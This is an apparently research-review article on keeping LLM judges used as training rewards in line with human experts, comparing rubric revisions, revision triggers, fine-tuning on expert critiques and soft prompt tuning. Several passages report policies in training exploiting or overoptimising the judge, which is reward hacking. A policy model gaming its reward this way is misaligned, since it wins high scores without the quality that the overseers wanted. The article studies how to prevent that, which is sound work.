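| 1 | None (original rubric) | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of each score | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limit for code that leaks memory | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limit for a similar fault in user interfaces | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Explanation before the score instead of after it | 28 | 0.57 |

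Four rounds of changes to the rubric's content did not improve the judge. The only clear gain came from having the judge write its explanation before its score. A language model writes its text in order, so an explanation can't influence a score that precedes it. Wahi concludes that constraints on how a judge answers work better than advice about what to value.

The evidence for this is thin. The final prompt matched only three more repositories than the original, and each figure comes from a single run with models from one family. Senior engineers scored only 15 of the repositories. A model tuned to match the engineers scored the other 39, so most of the table measures agreement between two models.

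In the same project, a prompt tuned on 15 repositories matched the reference scores on 80% of them, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. That means it matched on 12 of the 15 and on 16 of the other 39 (41%). Wahi attributes the drop to overfitting to the small set. The 15 were probably the ones the engineers had scored, in which case differences between human and model labels could also explain part of the gap.

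An early prototype of this loop shows the danger of choosing prompts by average error. One automatic revision replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder, so the judge's replies no longer contained scores and the software filled in a 3 every time. Because 3 was close to the average human score, the error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the broken prompt. This judge would have been useless as a training reward because every answer would have received the same score. Checking how well the judge ranked answers to the same prompt would have caught the fault.

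### Revising prompts as the cases change

*PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) studies when and how to revise a judge's prompt. In its system, a controller decides when to start a revision, a dispatcher chooses the method, a sample selector picks the labelled outputs to use, and an optimiser writes the new prompt.

The researchers compared five optimisers. In the simplest, Rubric Synthesis, a stronger language model writes six new rubrics and six revisions of the current one. Rubric Synthesis then tests all 12 alongside the current rubric on a few labelled outputs and keeps the best. GEPA uses a language model to analyse the judge's mistakes and gradually improves a collection of prompts. SIMBA adds rules and examples. The other two search for the most useful set of graded examples.

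The judges, GPT-5.4 nano and a version of Gemma 4, scored streams of 500 chatbot replies that already had human ratings. By default, the controller revised the prompt after items 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417. After item 214, the researchers abruptly changed the mix of replies so that the distribution of human scores shifted. For one of the three types of stream, the table shows how much revising the prompt reduced the GPT-5.4 nano judge's error, compared with a prompt that never changed. A negative figure means the revised prompt did worse.

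| Optimiser | Just before the shift | Just after | After the next revision | End of the stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric Synthesis (medium setting) | 58% | −12% | 11% | 25% |
| GEPA, then example selection | 51% | 21% | 26% | 27% |

With results pooled across all stream types, every combination of judge and optimiser tested on the shifted streams lost part of its advantage over the unchanged prompt at the shift. By the end, all of them were again better than that prompt, but most did not regain their earlier advantage. The best optimiser also differed between the two judges, so a method tuned on one model may not suit another.

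The slow recovery may come partly from how the system tested new prompts. By default, it wrote each revision from the outputs received since the last one, then tested it on the previous batch. At item 265, it wrote the revision from items 164 to 265, about half of which came from before the shift, and tested the candidates on items 96 to 163, all from before it. A prompt suited to the old mix therefore had the best chance of being selected. On another type of stream, the rubric that Rubric Synthesis chose at this point had about twice the error of the unchanged prompt. A team that revises a judge during training should test the candidates on its newest labels.

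Kleinkop and colleagues also replaced the fixed schedule with a trigger, which started a revision when the judge's average error over recent labelled replies reached a threshold. They tested windows of 20 and 50 replies and thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6. The most responsive setting, 20 replies and a threshold of 0.4, did best. With Rubric Synthesis, its error over the whole stream was 0.47, compared with 0.53 for the schedule and 0.56 for the least responsive trigger. With GEPA, its error was 0.49, but the paper gives two figures for the schedule, 0.59 and 0.55, so the trigger's advantage was either 0.10 or 0.06.

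These results favour fast responses, but the benefit may have come from the number of revisions rather than their timing. The most responsive trigger also fired most often. Since even its average error over the whole stream was above 0.4, it probably fired many times when nothing unusual had happened. A schedule with equally frequent revisions would have been a fairer comparison.

The controller also had a human score for every reply as soon as the judge had rated it, and a team with those scores would have little need for a judge. If people labelled only one reply in 50, a window of 20 labels would cover 1,000 replies, and the trigger would respond much more slowly.

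The researchers created the shift in this experiment by choosing the cases, and no policy was being trained. The results therefore don't show how well revised prompts work when a policy can exploit the judge's mistakes.

### Realigning a judge while a policy trains

Ye and Benton tested repeated updates against a policy in training, with strong Claude models standing in for human experts. In one setting, Qwen3-8B learned to write 1,000-word stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to turn AI alignment research proposals into detailed plans for a first experiment, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. The expert critiqued each output and then scored it out of 100. The judge was a copy of the model being trained, so it was much weaker than the expert.

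To find out how much improvement was possible, the researchers first trained each policy directly on the expert's scores. This raised the average expert score by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. They reported every other method's result as a percentage of that gain. Training with the weak judge, using the expert's own prompt and no updates, recovered 8% of the gain for stories and 39% for plans.

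Each round of rubric updates had these steps:

1. The current policy wrote new outputs, and the expert graded a sample of them.
2. A strong language model compared the expert's grading of ten outputs with the weak judge's and wrote a rubric to bring the two closer. This step stood in for an expert writing the rubric by hand.
3. The researchers repeated the second step 10 or 20 times, measured each rubric's advantage correlation with the expert, and combined the judge's scores under the best three.
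4. The policy trained against this judge for 50 steps.
5. The expert scored 100 new outputs. If the average had not clearly fallen, training continued for another 50 steps. If it had, the next round began.

The researchers checked so often because they found overoptimisation hard to reverse. These checks and the tests of competing rubrics used most of the expert's grades, while each rubric needed only ten critiques.

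For stories, four rounds recovered up to 35% of the gain with about 3,000 expert grades, roughly a fiftieth of the number used in direct training. Almost all of the improvement came in the first round. With later rubrics, nearly every story soon received a high score, and the policy quickly exploited them. Ye and Benton suggest that once a policy has trained against a judge, it becomes harder to change the judge's verdicts by editing its prompt.

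For research plans, rubric updates also recovered about 35%, slightly less than the weak judge had recovered with its original prompt. A rubric may give a stronger judge little new information.

Adding graded examples to the prompt generally worked worse than a rubric, and the policy exploited such prompts sooner. The exception was giving each story topic its own examples, which also recovered about 35%, with about 5,000 expert grades. The same approach did not help with the research plans.

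The researchers also tested two rules for selecting the outputs used to produce the rubric or examples. One picked outputs that the judge scored very differently on repeated attempts. The other picked those on which the judge and the expert disagreed most, which required the expert to grade about 100 outputs first. Neither produced a better judge than random selection. Two prompts written from the same outputs differed more in quality than the selection rules did on average, so writing and testing several rubrics was a better use of effort.

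### Fine-tuning on critiques

Ye and Benton had much more success when they trained the judge to imitate the expert's critiques and scores. They fine-tuned it once on outputs from the starting policy, then again at fixed intervals on outputs from the latest policy. After each judge update, they continued training the policy from its current state.

| Judge | Stories: gain recovered | Research plans: gain recovered |
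|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 8% | 39% |
| Updated rubrics | Up to 35% | About 35% |
| Fine-tuned, fewest critiques | About 80% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned, most critiques | 100% | 100% |

For stories, the smallest version started with 3,000 critiques and added 1,500 in each round, using about a twentieth as many expert grades as direct training. The largest started with 20,000 and added 10,000 per round, using about a third as many. For research plans, the smallest version needed about a tenth as many.

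After fine-tuning on a small batch of critiques, the story judge agreed with the expert less than it had with its original prompt. Agreement rose above the original prompt's level only with more critiques and repeated passes through them. The researchers therefore recommend a first batch in the thousands. A team with 200 critiques would probably do better to use them to write and test rubrics.

The written critiques seem to have been essential. When the researchers used as much data as for the largest version but trained a story judge to predict only the expert's score, the policy overoptimised within 200 steps in every round. Each update restored the judge's agreement with the expert, but the agreement soon collapsed again.

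The score-only judge in this comparison learned from less information and also produced a number directly instead of writing a critique first, so either difference could explain its failure. Another version suggests that the critiques themselves help. The researchers showed the judge an expert critique without the score, had it write its own assessment with that help, and then trained it to produce such assessments unaided. This worked as well as training on critiques and scores together, so human experts might be able to skip the scores for training outputs, although the team would still need scores or choices for its audits.

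Repeatedly fine-tuning the judge clearly helped with stories, where new policies reached the full gain only under the later judges. For research plans, further rounds often barely improved the judge's agreement with the expert, so most of the improvement may have come from the first batch.

### Tuning a soft prompt

Soft prompt tuning uses fewer computing resources than training the judge's own weights, which it leaves unchanged. A language model turns each word or part of a word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. Soft prompt tuning places extra embeddings before the text and adjusts them during training. These embeddings don't have to correspond to any words, so they can influence the judge in ways that written instructions can't.

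Janusko and colleagues used 32 of these embeddings, $P = (p_1,\dots,p_{32})$. For a prompt and reply with embeddings $e_1,\dots,e_n$, the judge receives the sequence

$$(p_1,\dots,p_{32},\,e_1,\dots,e_n).$$

Training makes the rounded average human rating $y$ as probable as possible, by reducing the loss

$$L(P) = -\log \Pr(y \mid P, e_1,\dots,e_n).$$

Training changes only $P$. In a model with 4,096 numbers per embedding, such as Llama 3.1 8B, $P$ contains 131,072 numbers, compared with about 8 billion in the model. A team can store a separate soft prompt for each criterion and remove one by leaving it out of the input. The method therefore falls between a prompt change and ordinary fine-tuning.

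The researchers trained soft prompts on 9,615 chatbot replies, each rated by three people, and tested them on another 1,941. With soft prompts, all four judges agreed with people more on all three criteria (bias, toxicity and personalisation) than they did with the short rubric. The tuned judges also did better than the same models given the longer human guideline. The guideline had raised agreement to 0.64 for the Llama judge that had used the toxicity scale backwards, and a soft prompt raised it to about 0.75. A tuned Qwen model with 9 billion parameters agreed with people more than GPT-5.6 Terra did on every criterion.

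These results slightly overstate how well the method works, because the main comparison used, for each soft prompt, whichever of two starting points did better on the test replies. The researchers also didn't compare the method with other ways of fine-tuning, or show how few ratings would be enough.

Agreement was lower on ToxiGen, which contains isolated statements rather than chatbot replies. The tuned Llama judge scored 0.41 and the tuned Qwen judge 0.62, both still much better than without tuning. This drop matters for policy training because a changing policy could similarly move outputs away from the training replies, and the team would then need to tune the soft prompt again.

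### When a new prompt is enough

The three kinds of update differ in what they can repair and how many labels they take:

| Update | Labels needed | What it can repair | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A few critiques, plus hundreds of scores to compare versions | Missing or misunderstood criteria | Gains stopped after one round in Ye and Benton's tests |
| Score conversion | 100 to 200 scores per criterion | A scale that is too generous or too narrow | Can't correct the ranking on a single criterion |
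| Weights or soft prompt | Thousands of critiques or ratings | Ranking errors that instructions don't remove | Too few critiques can make the judge worse |

A prompt change makes sense when the team can state the problem in a sentence. Labellers' criteria sometimes drift as they read new outputs. The team can add a new criterion to the prompt's rubric as soon as the labellers agree on it, whereas a fine-tuned judge would need enough new examples to outweigh the old ones. A prompt change is also easy to inspect and undo.

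A judge that has the right rule but applies it badly probably needs fine-tuning. One of Wahi's judges identified the relevant lines in code that silently discarded every error, but wrongly praised the code as defensive. Adding more explicit rules about other serious faults did not improve that project's results.

The choice between updating the rubric and fine-tuning the judge also depends on how much training remains. Ye and Benton's rubric updates helped for a few hundred steps and then brought little further improvement. That may be enough for a short final stage of training, especially if there is a limit on how far the policy can move. A team that plans several long rounds has more reason to pay for critiques early and fine-tune, since it can reuse them as training data in later rounds.

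A team can sensibly start with one careful rubric revision and test it on new random outputs. If the judge's ranking improves, the team can resume training and audit again later. If several quite different rubrics leave the ranking unchanged, another rewrite is unlikely to help, and the remaining budget would be better spent on critiques. If the team needs the judge's scores as absolute marks, it can convert them after whichever update it chooses.

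Changing prompts can save less than it seems to. Ye and Benton's rubric method used about 3,000 expert grades on stories, as many as the first batch in their smallest fine-tuning run. However, most of those grades were needed only to rank outputs or reveal a decline, so a score would have been enough. At the dollar a minute that Wen and colleagues paid for correct judgments, 3,000 two-minute scores would cost \$6,000, and 3,000 ten-minute critiques would cost \$30,000.

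### What human experts might change

Of these experiments, only Ye and Benton's updated a judge while a policy trained against it, and they involved no human labellers. The studies of score conversion, soft prompts and changing cases used human ratings, but these were collected in advance. None of these experiments shows that critiques from people can keep a judge reliable throughout a training run.

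Human critiques could be harder to learn from than Claude Opus's. Opus can write thousands of long critiques in a fairly uniform style, whereas people would write less, tire, and disagree about what makes a story good. The research-plan results may be especially favourable because the expert and the judge were both Claude models and may already have had similar standards. But people could do better than Opus in some ways, such as noticing that many stories share the same plot.

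A separate problem is that Opus both supplied the critiques and measured the improvement. Recovering 100% of the gain therefore means that the policy scored as well with Opus as one trained directly on Opus's scores. If both policies had learned to exploit a weakness in Opus, that would have counted as progress. Wen and colleagues found that people can make the same kind of mistake, so a study with human experts would need a separate group to compare the final policies.

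The number of critiques needed from people is unknown too. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and their smallest fine-tuning run started with 3,000 critiques. Collecting that many from a few specialists could take months. A useful first test would be to fine-tune a judge on critiques from several experts and compare its rankings with those of an expert left out of the training data. If its rankings matched the new expert's about as closely as the other experts' rankings did, it would have learned a shared standard, and a full training run would be worth the expense. If they matched only those of the experts in its training data, more critiques from the same people would mainly teach it their personal tastes.
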